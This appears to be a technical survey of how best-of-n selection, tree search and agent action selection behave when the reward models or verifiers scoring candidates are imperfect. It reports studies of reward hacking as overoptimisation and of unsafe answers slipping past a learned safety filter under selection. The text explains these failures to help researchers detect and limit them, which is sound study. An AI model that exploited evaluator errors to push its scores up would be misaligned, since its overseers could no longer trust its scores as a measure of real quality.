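If the two parts of a score, quality and error, each follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the highest of 100 scores averages about 3.5. Quality and error vary equally, so each contributes half of this on average. The winner's quality is therefore about 1.8, and its score overstates that quality by the same amount. A perfect evaluator would have picked a candidate with a quality of about 2.5. The winner is still far better than a random candidate, whose quality averages 0, and sampling more candidates raises the winner's quality further, to about 2.7 with 10,000 candidates.

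The result changes if the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that very large errors are rare but much more common than in a normal distribution. For example, suppose the chance of an error larger than x is 1/x² for any x above 1. The largest error is then typically about 12 among 100 candidates and about 120 among 10,000, while the best quality in the pool rises only from 2.5 to 3.9. The candidate with the largest error nearly always wins, and its quality is close to that of a randomly chosen candidate. Sampling a few candidates still improves the choice, but the winner's expected quality falls to about 0.3 with 100 candidates and 0.03 with 10,000, even as its score keeps rising.

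This is overoptimisation, where stronger selection raises the score but lowers the true quality. Many papers call it reward hacking, although in best-of-n it comes from selecting answers that the evaluator overrates, not from any attempt by the generator to exploit the evaluator.

This kind of selection can also favor answers that an evaluator wrongly accepted. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (2026) considers systems that filter candidates with a learned safety model and then keep the one with the highest reward. Some unsafe answers get through the filter, and if they tend to have high reward scores, the system will return them more often than their share of the pool would suggest.

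### How far best-of-n moves from the generator

Best-of-n can change the output only to a limited extent. For any given answer, u is the fraction of all the generator's possible answers that score below it. For a random candidate, every value of u between 0 and 1 is equally likely. For the best of n candidates, u has probability density n·u^(n−1), which concentrates near 1 as n grows.

The usual measure of the change is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It takes how many times more likely selection has made each output, and averages the logarithm of that ratio over the outputs the system returns. For best-of-n it is

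∫₀¹ n·u^(n−1) · log(n·u^(n−1)) du = log n − (n − 1)/n

The log n term comes from the factor n in the density. The average of log u is −1/n, and multiplying it by n − 1 gives the other term. With natural logarithms, the divergence is 1.4 for ten candidates, 3.6 for 100 and 8.2 for 10,000.

These figures are exact only if no two candidates are the same. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves upper bounds for real language models, which can produce the same output more than once. The formula can overstate the change because, for example, selection changes nothing if a generator always gives the same answer.

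The density never exceeds n, so selection can make an output at most n times as likely as it was. If a generator produces a certain harmful answer once in a million samples, best-of-100 will return it at most once in 10,000 requests, however flawed the evaluator is. The bound limits how unusual the outputs become, but it doesn't guarantee that they are good.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the standard measurement of how quality changes with this divergence in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human ratings were too expensive, so they used a fixed "gold" reward model instead. They trained other reward models on its preferences, used those models to guide the selection, and scored the results with the gold model. According to *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), the gold score first rose with the square root of the divergence and then declined. The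 rise fits the example with normal errors, where quality grows roughly with the square root of log n.

Gao and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to train generators against the same kind of reward model. According to a summary of the paper on GreaterWrong, reinforcement learning took much more divergence than best-of-n for the same amount of optimisation. Equal divergence therefore doesn't mean equal risk for the two methods.

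A small fault at the top of the ranking is enough to produce the decline. Suppose an answer's true quality equals its rank u for the lowest-scoring 95% of answers, but is zero for the top 5%. The evaluator is right about nearly everything. The expected quality of the best of n is then

n/(n + 1) · 0.95^(n+1)

A single random answer has an expected quality of 0.45. Choosing among four raises this to 0.62, the maximum. With 14 candidates it falls to 0.43, lower than for a random answer, because there is a 51% chance that at least one candidate comes from the bad 5%, and the evaluator picks a bad candidate whenever there is one. With 50 candidates it is 0.07. Testing this evaluator on ordinary answers would reveal little of the problem, since it would score 95% of them exactly right.

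### Tuning the strength of selection

Khalaf and colleagues formally defined this rise and fall. In their definition, increasing a selection method's setting, such as n, raises both the expected score and the divergence from the generator. Reward hacking occurs if, past some threshold, increasing the setting further lowers the expected true quality. They proved that for best-of-n, the expected true quality changes direction at most once as n grows. It can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise.

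Because there is at most one turning point, finding the best n is a simple calculation once the developer has a sample of answers with both the evaluator's scores and true scores. Their algorithm, HedgeTune, converts the evaluator's scores to ranks u and estimates q(u), the average true quality at each rank. It then finds the n for which

∫₀¹ q(u) · (1 + n ln u) · u^(n−1) du = 0

At this point, increasing n slightly would neither help nor hurt. In the example with the bad 5%, this happens at n = 3.9, so the algorithm would choose n = 4.

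The calculation is easy, but the true scores may be hard to get, because they have to come from people, from a check that is too slow for everyday use, or from a stronger judge. If the judge makes the same mistakes as the evaluator, the chosen n will be too high. The developer also has to assume that future requests will resemble the sample and that the generator will stay the same. Even then, an n that suits the average request may be too high for some requests and too low for others.

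Soft best-of-n favors high-scoring candidates without always choosing the top one. It draws n candidates and picks candidate i with a probability proportional to e^(λr_i), where r_i is its score. If three candidates score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.2 and λ is 5, their chances of being picked are 61%, 37% and 2%. A λ of zero makes the choice random, and a very large λ gives ordinary best-of-n. HedgeTune can also choose λ for a fixed n.

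Khalaf and colleagues first tested this on 60,000 responses to one summarisation request. They set the evaluator's score equal to the true quality except among the highest-scoring responses, where a higher score meant lower quality. Even when only the top 5% were misscored this way, soft selection with the best λ gave about 10% more true quality than ordinary best-of-n, starting from about 50 candidates.

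In a more realistic test, they trained small reward models on the preferences of a fixed one, whose scores again served as the truth. Some of the training sets had 25% label noise to imitate disagreement between human raters. The small models then scored 12,600 responses to each of 800 prompts. Where quality rose and then fell under ordinary best-of-n, soft selection with a tuned λ kept it at its peak. For reward models whose scores conflicted with the true scores throughout, the best λ was zero.

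Soft selection therefore needs the same true scores as tuning n does. It also saves no computation, because the system still generates and scores every candidate. It offers protection when n is already large, but it sometimes discards the best answer even when the evaluator correctly identified it.

The same paper proposes a variant called best-of-Poisson, which draws a random number of candidates for each request and keeps the highest-scoring one. With a single setting, it comes very close to the theoretically best trade-off between score and divergence. It can still overoptimise, so it needs tuning too.

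*Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) adds two more settings: the generator's temperature and the weights of several reward models used together. Calibrating the weights reduced reward hacking on maths problems and questions about images while preserving performance. The analysis also shows that combining reward models works better when they are diverse, as with a vote among judges.

### Competition between correct and wrong answers

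When every answer is either correct or wrong, best-of-n succeeds only if the highest-scoring correct candidate scores higher than every wrong one. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, work out what this means as n grows.

Suppose the scores of correct answers follow a normal distribution with mean μ_c and standard deviation σ_c, and those of wrong answers one with mean μ_w and standard deviation σ_w. With two candidates, selection helps if μ_c is larger than μ_w. With very many candidates, the highest scores lie far above both means and the group with the larger spread wins. Accuracy therefore rises at first and later falls towards zero if

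μ_c > μ_w and σ_w > σ_c

In the earlier example with normal errors, more candidates always helped because the errors varied equally for good and bad answers. Here the evaluator's errors vary more for wrong answers than for correct ones, so sampling more candidates can make the chosen one worse even if the errors are normally distributed.

The highest scores of the two groups draw level at roughly

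n* = exp((μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²))

If correct answers score one point higher than wrong ones on average, with a standard deviation of 1 for correct answers and 1.4 for wrong ones, n* is about 23. If the standard deviation for wrong answers is 1.2 instead, n* is about 270,000, so the decline would never matter in practice. A small difference in spread can determine whether best-of-100 is safe. The formula is only a rough guide because it ignores the share of candidates that are correct.

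Even when an imperfect evaluator would eventually choose a correct answer given enough candidates, its chance of failure can fall slowly as the number of candidates, n, grows. If its scores are normally distributed, that chance falls only as a power of n, rather than exponentially as it would with perfect selection.

To see which case is typical, Yano and colleagues used six recent reward models to score Brown and colleagues' collection of 10,000 samples per problem. The data covered 2,878 problem-generator pairs. Correct answers had higher average scores, but wrong answers' scores often varied more, so the conditions for an eventual decline are common.

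They also propose a way to stop sampling early without true scores. As the scores come in, the system fits two normal distributions to them and treats the one with the higher mean as the scores of correct answers. If the other distribution has the larger spread, the system estimates n* and stops once it has drawn that many candidates. It always draws at least 32, because the estimate is unreliable for smaller numbers.

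With RAMO-Llama3.1-8B, a reward model that was especially prone to overoptimisation, this method was more accurate than ordinary best-of-n on problems where accuracy declined with more samples, and it used far fewer samples. It did not improve accuracy on problems where accuracy kept rising. The method adds almost no computation, but it works only if one group contains the correct answers and the other the wrong ones. If every candidate is wrong, the system could still fit two groups and treat the higher-scoring one as correct.

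Whether to keep the top-scoring candidate or use a pass/fail check also depends on how reliable the evaluator's highest scores are. Iyengar tested a score that combines many weak evaluators. On MATH-500, keeping the candidate with the highest combined score gave 86–93% accuracy, compared with about 81% for picking among answers that judges had approved. On GPQA, the same method gave about 43%, compared with 46–49% for a single judge call. A developer would need a labelled sample of the task to find out in advance whether the highest scores are reliable.

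### Penalties for unfamiliar answers

Reward models learn from a limited set of answers and tend to be less reliable on answers unlike those. A larger pool of candidates contains more unusual answers, and some of them get high scores they don't deserve. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) therefore subtract a penalty from each answer's score based on how unfamiliar the answer is. Researchers call this pessimism because it assumes an uncertain score is too high.

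To measure unfamiliarity, they train a small network to predict the reward model's internal representation of an answer, T. The training answers are ordinary samples from the generator, so the network's prediction P is accurate for typical answers and less accurate for unusual ones. The adjusted score is

r − λ‖P − T‖²

where r is the original score and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The system keeps the candidate with the highest adjusted score.

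They tested the method with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct as the generator and up to 512 candidates per question. The small network was trained only on answers to GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. MATH-500 has harder maths problems, and BigBench-Hard covers other kinds of reasoning. The table gives the highest accuracy at any n, followed by the accuracy at n = 512.

| Test | Reward model alone | Penalty alone | Both together |
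|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3% → 71.5% | 81.3% → 80.3% | 82.6% → 81.1% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5% → 8.5% | 13.6% → 11.9% | 12.3% → 10.1% |
| BigBench-Hard | 17.3% → 1.7% | 22.9% → 22.1% | 18.5% → 11.0% |

On GSM8K, the combination removed most of the decline and reached a higher peak than the reward model alone. On the other two tests, ignoring the reward model and choosing the most familiar answer worked best. On BigBench-Hard, the reward model's top choice among 512 candidates was almost always wrong, so giving its score any weight made the results worse.

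Part of the gain may come from filtering out badly formatted answers, which a simple program could also do. Yu and colleagues note that the penalty favours answers in the form that the prompt required. In one example, the reward model ranked a long, wrong solution first out of 1,000, and the penalty moved it to 996th. That solution also failed to give its answer in the required form.

Training the small network requires only prompts and samples from the generator, not correctness labels. Evaluating the penalty takes about as much compute as running the reward model again, and the two can run in parallel. However, the developer needs access to the reward model's internal values, so the method can't be used with a judge available only through a public interface. The developer also has to choose λ. On GSM8K, values of 0.6 and 0.8 both worked well, but the results on the other tests show that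 the best value depends on how far the reward model can be trusted.

Making the small network better at prediction can make selection worse. A larger version predicted the internal representations more accurately, but selecting with it gave a peak accuracy of about 80% on GSM8K, compared with about 82% for the lighter versions. The larger version also predicted unusual answers better, so its errors separated them less clearly from ordinary ones.

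Penalizing unfamiliar answers can also lead an evaluator to discard correct ones. On a hard problem, the only correct solution among hundreds may use an unusual method.

A stricter form of pessimism limits how far the whole selection can move from the generator's usual output. According to Yu and colleagues, Huang and colleagues (2025) used this limit to stop accuracy from falling as n grows, but their method struggled to beat ordinary best-of-n with a well-chosen n. Which method is better depends partly on how success is measured. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) judges methods by how often the chosen answer wins a pairwise comparison, rather than by its average quality. It proves that earlier approaches are not optimal by this measure and proposes a variant of best-of-n that provably avoids reward hacking.

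## What changes when the evaluator scores unfinished answers?

Best-of-n spends as much computation on an answer that goes wrong in its first line as on one that is right throughout. Tree search is meant to avoid this waste by dropping bad starts early. But the evaluator has less information when it scores an unfinished answer, and once the system drops a start, nobody learns how it would have ended.

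### Beam search

Step-level beam search extends a fixed number of unfinished answers in parallel. Yu, Li and Wang (2025), in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, use a simple version:

1. The generator writes K different first steps. A step is usually a line or a short paragraph.
2. The evaluator scores all K, and the system keeps the b highest.
3. The generator writes K/b continuations of each one it kept, which makes K candidates again.
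4. The system repeats the scoring and extending until all b answers are finished.
5. If the user needs a single answer, the evaluator makes one more choice among the b finished ones.

With K = 64 and b = 8, the evaluator assigns 640 scores over a ten-step answer. At each step, the system permanently discards 56 of the 64 candidates.

An invented search tree shows the effect one bad score can have. The problem is to count the whole numbers from 1 to 60 that are divisible by 4 or 6, and the generator proposes two first steps.

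| Opening step | Score for the opening | Final answer | Score for the finished answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 are divisible by 4, 10 by 6, and 5 by both | 0.6 | 20 (correct) | 0.9 |
| 15 are divisible by 4, 10 by 6, and none by both | 0.7 | 25 (wrong) | 0.3 |

Beam search with K = 2 and b = 1 keeps only the second opening, and every continuation of it ends at 25. The evaluator gives the finished answer only 0.3, but the search has already dropped the other opening, so it has no better answer to compare. Best-of-2 with the same evaluator finishes both answers and returns 20. Beam search would also have found the right answer, 20, if it had kept two openings, but this would have doubled the work.

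Longer answers give the evaluator more chances to drop the last good branch. If the chance is 5% at every step, the evaluator will lose that branch about 40% of the time over ten steps.

### Monte Carlo tree search

Monte Carlo tree search keeps the whole tree in memory, so it can return to a branch that it neglected earlier. It works in rounds, each with four stages:

1. Selection: starting from the request, the system follows the most promising branch until it reaches a step with no continuations yet.
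2. Expansion: the generator writes several possible next steps.
3. Evaluation: the generator completes each new step into one or more full answers, and the evaluator scores them.
4. Backpropagation: the system uses these scores to update the value of every step on the way back to the request.

"Most promising" has to allow for branches that the system has hardly tried. Cheng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Think More, Hallucinate Less*, use a standard formula for this, called UCT:

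UCT(s) = V(s) + w √(ln N(p) / N(s))

V(s) is the average score of the answers that passed through step s, N(s) is the number of visits to s, and N(p) is the number of visits to the step before it. The weight w, which they set to 0.4, controls how much the system explores. Suppose a step has been visited ten times and leads to two branches. The first averages 0.6 after eight visits, and the second averages 0.5 after two. Their UCT scores are 0.81 and 0.93, so the system tries the second branch next despite its lower average.

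The evaluator scores answers only in the third stage, but those scores determine the selection in every later round and the final choice of answer. In the tiny tree, the system would complete both openings at once, find values of 0.9 and 0.3, and concentrate on the first, so the misleading early scores would not affect its choice. This method takes a great deal of computation because the generator has to write many full answers to choose one step. It also depends on the evaluator scoring finished answers well.

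### Is this step correct, or will this path succeed?

Beam search needs scores for unfinished answers. These usually come from a process reward model, which rates the latest step, or a value model, which estimates the whole attempt's chance of success. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) notes that researchers sometimes call both "process reward models".

The difference matters because a step's value depends on which generator continues from it, while its correctness doesn't. "15 are divisible by 4 and 10 by 6" is a true statement. A strong generator will nearly always go on to subtract the overlap, so the step has a high value. A weak one may not, which would give the same step a low value. A wrong step can also have a high value if the generator tends to correct the error later.

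The average chance of success can also undervalue a partial answer when a search can try many continuations. *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* (Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi, 2025) instead defines a partial answer's value by whether any continuation leads to a correct solution. If 10% of continuations succeed, an ordinary value model gives the partial answer a low score, but a system that samples 50 independent continuations has a 99.5% chance of producing at least one correct solution.

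The two kinds of score also combine differently. If each score is the chance that one step is correct, multiplying the scores gives a reasonable estimate for the whole answer. If each score already predicts the final outcome, multiplying them counts the same risk several times, so the last score is the better summary. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) confirmed this in best-of-8 tests, where the last score worked best for models trained on labels that predict success, and the product or the minimum worked better for models trained on labels from people or a judge.

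A developer can also train one evaluator to give both scores. *Better Process Supervision with Bi-directional Rewarding Signals* (2025) does this with a correctness label and a value label for each step.

### How developers label steps, and why the labels are noisy

Having people check every line of a long derivation is slow and expensive, so developers commonly use Monte Carlo estimation instead. A developer cuts an answer off after some step, has a model complete it N times, and counts how many completions, M, reach the known final answer. The soft label for the step is M/N. The hard label is 1 if at least one completion succeeds and 0 otherwise.

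Zhang and colleagues, who work on Alibaba's Qwen models, used eight completions per step, so labelling a ten-step answer takes 80 completions. Another method takes less computation by giving every step the label of the one finished answer it came from, but *Better Process Supervision with Bi-directional Rewarding Signals* describes the resulting estimates as less accurate.

These labels measure a step's value for the model that completes the solution, but developers use them as if they measured correctness. *SCAN* (2025) traces the noise in the labels to this model's mistakes, which can make a label too low or too high. If a step is correct but the problem is so hard that only 10% of completions succeed, all eight completions will fail 43% of the time, and the step will get a hard label of 0. If the step is wrong, a completion may still reach the right answer by ignoring the error or making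 a second one that cancels it.

The second kind of mistake is common on hard problems. Zhang and colleagues had people read solutions by Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct that ended in the right answer. The share with a flawed step was 5.1% on GSM8K's school problems, 11.9% on the harder MATH set, and, on two sets of competition-level problems, 27.4% for OlympiadBench and 43.4% for Omni-MATH.

They then trained process reward models on labels from different sources. The table shows each model's F1 score for finding the first wrong step in a solution, and how often it chose a correct answer in best-of-8. F1 is the harmonic mean of how often the model located the first error in a flawed solution and how often it accepted an error-free one.

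| Source of labels | Labelled solutions | Finding the first error (F1) | Best-of-8 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completions | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9% |
| Judge (Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct) | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| Completions and judge agree | about 350,000 | 46.3 | 65.7% |
| People | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9% |

The human-labeled dataset was the smallest and gave by far the best error detection, but it also gave the lowest best-of-8 accuracy. This is partly because best-of-8 checks only the final answer, so a model's score doesn't improve when it rejects correct answers with faulty reasoning, or drop when it overlooks the faults. A developer who tunes a process reward model on best-of-n alone may therefore end up with something close to an outcome reward model.

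Filtering helped more on a larger set. Zhang and colleagues started with 3 million examples and kept the 1.5 million on which the completions and the judge agreed on where the first error was. With hard labels, F1 rose from 40.2 to 66.5. With soft labels, it rose only to 49.3, perhaps because soft labels give lower scores to correct steps on difficult problems. Their released 7-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, reached 73.5, but on Omni-MATH it located the first error in only 55.2% of the flawed solutions.

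Another approach keeps the noisy labels and corrects them during training. In *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026), the process reward model revises the original labels by combining them with its own confidence. This raised its average F1 by up to 27 points compared with training on the uncorrected labels.

### How accurate must the evaluator be?

In *When is Tree Search Useful for LLM Planning?*, Chen, White and colleagues (2024) measured how accurate tree search needs its evaluator to be. Their generator, CodeLlama-13B-Instruct, wrote database queries and short Python programs for school maths problems. They simulated evaluators of different accuracy, each of which returned the true score s with probability τ and 1 − s otherwise, so a wrong program could get a perfect score.

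The study compared tree search with reranking, another name for best-of-n. Tree search did consistently worse than reranking when the evaluator's accuracy, τ, was 0.8 or less. At about 0.9, its performance rose sharply and it began to outperform reranking. Tree search also took at least 10 to 20 times as long, mainly because the generator had to complete so many partial programs.

The search was probably more sensitive to errors because it gave each new step the highest score among its completions. The highest of several noisy scores tends to be an overestimate, a problem known as the winner's curse. If a step has five completions and all are wrong, an evaluator that reverses 20% of its scores will rate at least one of them highly 67% of the time. If it reverses 10%, this happens 41% of the time.

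The real evaluators of the time were rarely good enough. GPT-4-Turbo preferred the correct program in about 76% of pairs on the two sets of database questions and 93.8% on the maths problems. Evaluators were much more accurate when they were shown the results of running the programs. On Spider, the easier database set, this raised GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy from 67.0% to 90.0%. But even with that improved evaluator, tree search solved 66.0% of the tasks, compared with 67.0% for reranking.

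Chen, White and colleagues examined tasks that reranking solved but tree search didn't. At least half of these failures happened because the evaluator scored a wrong program above a correct one. Once a wrong partial program had a high score, the search hardly explored anything else. With a perfect simulated evaluator, tree search did beat reranking on Spider, by 76.2% to 71.0%, so it could make use of accurate scores.

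### Why an early lead can disappear

The simulated evaluators made random errors at a fixed rate. Yu, Li and Wang instead tested trained evaluators and varied the amount of search. They used two generators, Mistral 7B and DeepSeekMath 7B, and trained a value model and a process reward model from each. They compared the coverage of beam search and independent sampling when both produced the same number of finished answers.

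Search was well ahead of sampling when the system finished only one answer. On GSM8K, search with a process reward model had over 20 points more coverage than a single sample. By 16 answers it had fallen behind sampling, and at 32 it was about 5 points behind. On MATH, search with a value model lost its lead at four answers and was about 20 points behind at 32. Search with a process reward model ended nearly 30 points behind.

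Search did worse even though it used more computation per finished answer, because it generated eight candidates at every step for each one it kept. Generating more candidates for each one kept, with the number of finished answers fixed, did not help and sometimes lowered coverage.

To find the cause, Yu, Li and Wang examined the problems that search with a value model failed to solve. They called a partial answer valid if at least one of four completions on GSM8K, or one of 16 on MATH, reached the right result. In 77–89% of the failures, the system had valid partial answers at some step and discarded all of them. In the rest, the generator failed to produce a valid one. Some of the discarded answers may have had only a slim chance of success, because a single correct completion made them valid.

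Value-model search fell furthest behind independent sampling on the hardest problems, where search should be most useful. With DeepSeekMath and 32 answers, it was 3.1 points behind on MATH's easiest level and 23.9 points behind on the hardest. When the training data left out the hardest level, the gap there grew to 32.8 points. Good partial answers are rarer on hard problems, so a single misranking is more likely to remove them all.

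Coverage overstates the advantage of independent sampling, though. If the same fallible evaluator has to pick the final answer from the 32 samples, much of that advantage may disappear.

Two changes made the individual selection steps more reliable. The first was to draw partial answers at random, giving those with higher scores a better chance, as soft best-of-n does with finished answers. On problems harder than, or otherwise unlike, those in the training data, this raised the share of steps at which a valid partial answer survived by up to 11.8 percentage points. The second was to complete each partial answer once and score the result. Using that score alone worked better than combining it with the partial answer's score, which suggests that these evaluators were more reliable on complete answers. Yu, Li and Wang did not test whether either change restored the search's lead.

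### What later evaluators have changed

The process reward models in that experiment were trained on Math-Shepherd, a public set of labels made by completing partial answers. A 7-billion-parameter model that Zhang and colleagues trained on the same set scored 28.9 at finding the first error, compared with 73.5 for the model they released. Cinquin and colleagues used the released model, with Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct as the generator, on 23 sets of maths problems.

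Best-of-8 was correct on 72.7% of problems on average, the best beam search on 71.9% and Monte Carlo tree search on 71.2%. The differences were not statistically significant, but the tree searches generated many more tokens. At least one of eight independent samples was correct on 79.8% of problems, so better selection could have improved the best-of-8 result. A greedy search that followed the highest-scoring step did no better when it chose from 20 candidates (71.2%) than from six (71.6%).

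The scores' correlation with the correctness of the result was about 0.5 near the end of an answer, but only about 0.37 ten steps earlier. Some of this difference is unavoidable, because even a perfect value model can't predict with certainty how an unfinished answer will turn out. Best-of-n can use the later, more reliable scores, while beam search has to rely on the early ones. Monte Carlo tree search used only scores for finished answers in this experiment, which may explain why it held up fairly well.

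Better step labels therefore did not give tree search an advantage over best-of-n, at least for this pair of models. The type of evaluator also matters. On JETTS, a benchmark for judges, the judges were worse than process reward models at guiding beam search.

Scoring unfinished answers has also worked outside mathematics. *KARL* (2026), from Databricks, describes an agent that searches document collections. On BrowseComp-Plus, where each answer is one entity that fits several clues, a version trained for this task scored 59.6. Search guided by a value model, with 17 candidate trajectories, raised the score to 70.4.

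The evaluator may not account for all of this large gain. A related version of the agent, trained on two tasks, rose from 58.5 to 69.5 without a value model, by running 20 attempts in parallel and having a model write one answer from them all. We can't tell from these results which method is better, because they come from different versions of the agent and different numbers of attempts. But improvement over a single attempt is weak evidence for guided search, since the agent can also improve without it.

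According to the 2026 survey by Wei and colleagues, tree search belongs mainly in fields where a system can check the final result reliably, such as mathematics with known answers and code with tests. Studies in those fields routinely report gains of 10–40% over a single answer generated by choosing the most likely token at each step. The gains are usually marginal for open-ended writing, and more search can lower accuracy when the evaluator's scores track correctness poorly. In such cases, the survey recommends reranking a few samples or taking a vote among them.

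The survey also recommends choosing how to combine scores based on the evaluator. If the evaluator is a set of tests, it makes sense to keep the highest score among a step's completions, because one passing program is enough. With a noisier evaluator, as in most mathematics, the average is steadier. As a rule of thumb, the survey suggests using 20–30% of the computation for evaluation.

Some methods avoid scoring unfinished answers. In MCTSr and a similar system, LLaMA-Berry, every node in the search tree is a complete solution, and each branch is an attempt to rewrite it. The evaluator always has a complete solution to score, but the generator has to write all of it before getting any feedback.

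### How often to evaluate

Beam search scores every step, while best-of-n scores only the finished answer. *Rethinking Optimal Verification Granularity for Compute-Efficient Test-Time Scaling* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2025) introduces variable-granularity search, which covers the range between them. Its main setting, g, is the number of steps between evaluations.

In each cycle, the evaluator scores the current candidates and the system keeps the best. The generator extends each survivor by g − 1 steps without scoring, then writes several alternatives for the following step, which become the next cycle's candidates. With four alternatives and g = 1, the generator writes four steps for every step an answer advances. With g = 3, it writes six steps for every three, or two per step, and the evaluator scores a third as many candidates.

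Checking every step turned out to be wasteful. For one small process reward model, more than half of the score changes over two steps were smaller than 1% of the scale. A new step often finishes a calculation or restates a result, which gives the evaluator little new to judge.

The best checking frequency depended on the generator. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which is strong at mathematics for its size, checking every third step gave about 88% accuracy on MATH-500. Checking every step took four times the computation to reach 87.5%. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a weaker model without special training in mathematics, did best with a check at every step. A strong generator can usually write several correct steps in a row, so it can go longer between checks than a weak one.

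Findings on difficulty are mixed. On MATH, harder problems needed more frequent checks. On AIME, a harder set of competition problems, less frequent checks often did better with a moderate or large computing budget. Chen, Lu and colleagues suggest that AIME problems benefit from broader exploration, or that the evaluator's step scores are less useful there. If the second explanation is right, adding checks to a difficult problem helps only as long as the evaluator's step scores remain useful.

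They also chose g in advance based on difficulty and the number of samples, using results on 250 other problems. With 64 samples per problem, this gave 90.1% on MATH-500, compared with 87.0% for beam search and 87.6% for best-of-n, with about half the computation. A variant of beam search that explores more diverse answers reached 89.2%, so most of the benefit over that method was the reduced computation. The tuning problems came from the same benchmark as the test, and a developer with a new kind of task would have to tune g again.

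With a large budget, using a 7-billion-parameter evaluator at every second step also worked better than using a 1.5-billion-parameter one at every step. The larger evaluator makes better decisions, and using it half as often gives it fewer chances to discard a good answer.

The number of candidates can also vary from step to step. *Uncertainty-Aware Budget Allocation for Efficient LLM Tree Search* (2026) points out that many of the candidates for a step are near-duplicates, so sampling a fixed number wastes computation. If ten candidates all do the same sum in different words, choosing among them achieves nothing. The paper proposes sampling more candidates at steps where the generator is uncertain.

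### Tree search against factual errors

Most of this research uses math problems, where a program can compare the final answer with a known result. HaluSearch, a system by Cheng and colleagues, instead applies Monte Carlo tree search to factual questions, treating each sentence of an answer as a step.

In one example from HaluSearch, the question is whether people in medieval times could easily catch unicorns. One possible first sentence says no, unicorns were not easily caught. That is literally true, but it treats unicorns as real, and one continuation describes the remote places where they live. Another first sentence says that unicorns were mythical creatures, and it leads to the right answer. An evaluator that checked only whether each sentence was true might accept both openings. HaluSearch completes each opening several times and judges the results.

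At each expansion, the generator writes ten possible next sentences and completes each one five times. GPT-4 then scores the completed answers from 1 to 5, where 5 means the most hallucination, so the scale has to be reversed before the UCT formula can use it. The search stops after 20 rounds, or earlier if it finds an answer with a good enough score.

Llama3.1-8B-Instruct answered 35.6% of questions correctly on HaluEval-QA, a set of factual questions, when it gave a single answer to each. Best-of-20 raised this to 37.8%, and HaluSearch raised it to 45.4%. On TruthfulQA, which targets common misconceptions, accuracy was 24.5% with single answers, 43.5% with best-of-20 and 47.5% with HaluSearch. HaluSearch also had the highest accuracy on the other four sets, three of which are in Chinese, and when Qwen2-7B-Instruct was the generator.

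However, the comparison with best-of-20 isn't equal. A single expansion in HaluSearch uses 50 completed answers, so 20 rounds could use 1,000. A fairer test would give best-of-n the same amount of computation. GPT-4, which guided the search, also graded the final results using the correct answers.

Search helped less when the generator was rarely right without it. On SimpleQA, a set of short, difficult factual questions, HaluSearch raised Llama's accuracy only from 3.0% to 8.5%.

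Cheng and colleagues also replaced GPT-4 with an evaluator trained from the same small model as the generator. When this evaluator gave only a score, accuracy on HaluEval-QA was 42.6%. When it wrote a critique before scoring, accuracy rose to 46.2%, slightly above the result with GPT-4. GPT-4 had written the critiques and scores used to train the evaluator, with the correct answers in its prompt, so the small model learned from better-informed judgments than it could have produced alone.

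A further model was trained to save time by deciding which questions and sentences needed a search. Searching throughout took 53.3 seconds per question on average and gave 42.6% accuracy with the score-only evaluator. Searching only where the risk of hallucination looked highest took 25.4 seconds and gave 37.6%, about the same as best-of-20 with GPT-4 as the evaluator.

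## How well does selection work when an agent must act turn by turn?

An agent working on a software project may install a package, edit a file or delete a folder. Each action changes the environment (the computer or room where the agent works), and the next action has to start from the result. To apply best-of-n to this kind of work, a system can either let the agent finish several separate attempts, or trajectories, and keep one, or have the generator propose several actions at every turn and execute only one.

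An evaluator that compares finished trajectories can use error messages, test results and the final state of the files, but by then it is too late to improve any attempt. It can steer an attempt under way if it chooses each action instead, but then it has to predict what an action will do.

Suppose a task takes ten decisions, the generator gets each one right 80% of the time, and any mistake ruins the attempt. A single attempt then succeeds 11% of the time. A perfect evaluator choosing among four finished attempts would raise the success rate to 37%. A perfect evaluator choosing among four actions at every turn would raise it to 98%, because a turn would go wrong only if all four candidates were wrong. Even a mediocre evaluator that raised the share of right decisions from 80% to 90% would raise the success rate to 35%, but one that lowered the share to 70% would cut it to 3%. Real agents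 can often recover from mistakes, so both the gains and the losses are smaller in practice.

### Environments that cannot be copied or rewound

Tree search needs to go back to an earlier point and try something else. This is easy with a maths answer, because the system only has to copy the text up to that point. *Guided Search Strategies in Non-Serializable Environments with Applications to Software Engineering Agents* (Zainullina, Golubev and colleagues, 2025) calls an environment non-serializable if a system cannot save its state at an arbitrary moment and restore it later. An agent in such an environment can only go forward, so it has to repair its mistakes as it goes.

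Their main example is the Docker container, an isolated software environment in which coding agents often work. A tool called CRIU can save a running container, but it doesn't reliably preserve shared memory or the channels programs use to communicate. Background programs may also be restored with different ID numbers and lose their links to the programs that started them.

The alternative is to start a fresh container and rerun all the agent's commands. This means waiting again for every compilation and test run, and the result may still differ because commands can depend on the time, process scheduling, or outside servers.

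Monte Carlo tree search therefore can't be used, and neither can any other method that runs several continuations from the same state. The system can still choose among finished attempts if it can create several fresh environments. That is normal on a benchmark, but an agent working on a user's own machine has only that machine, as Bhandari, Gupta and colleagues (2026) point out in *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents*. Choosing each action before executing it requires only one environment.

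### Choosing actions, trajectories or both

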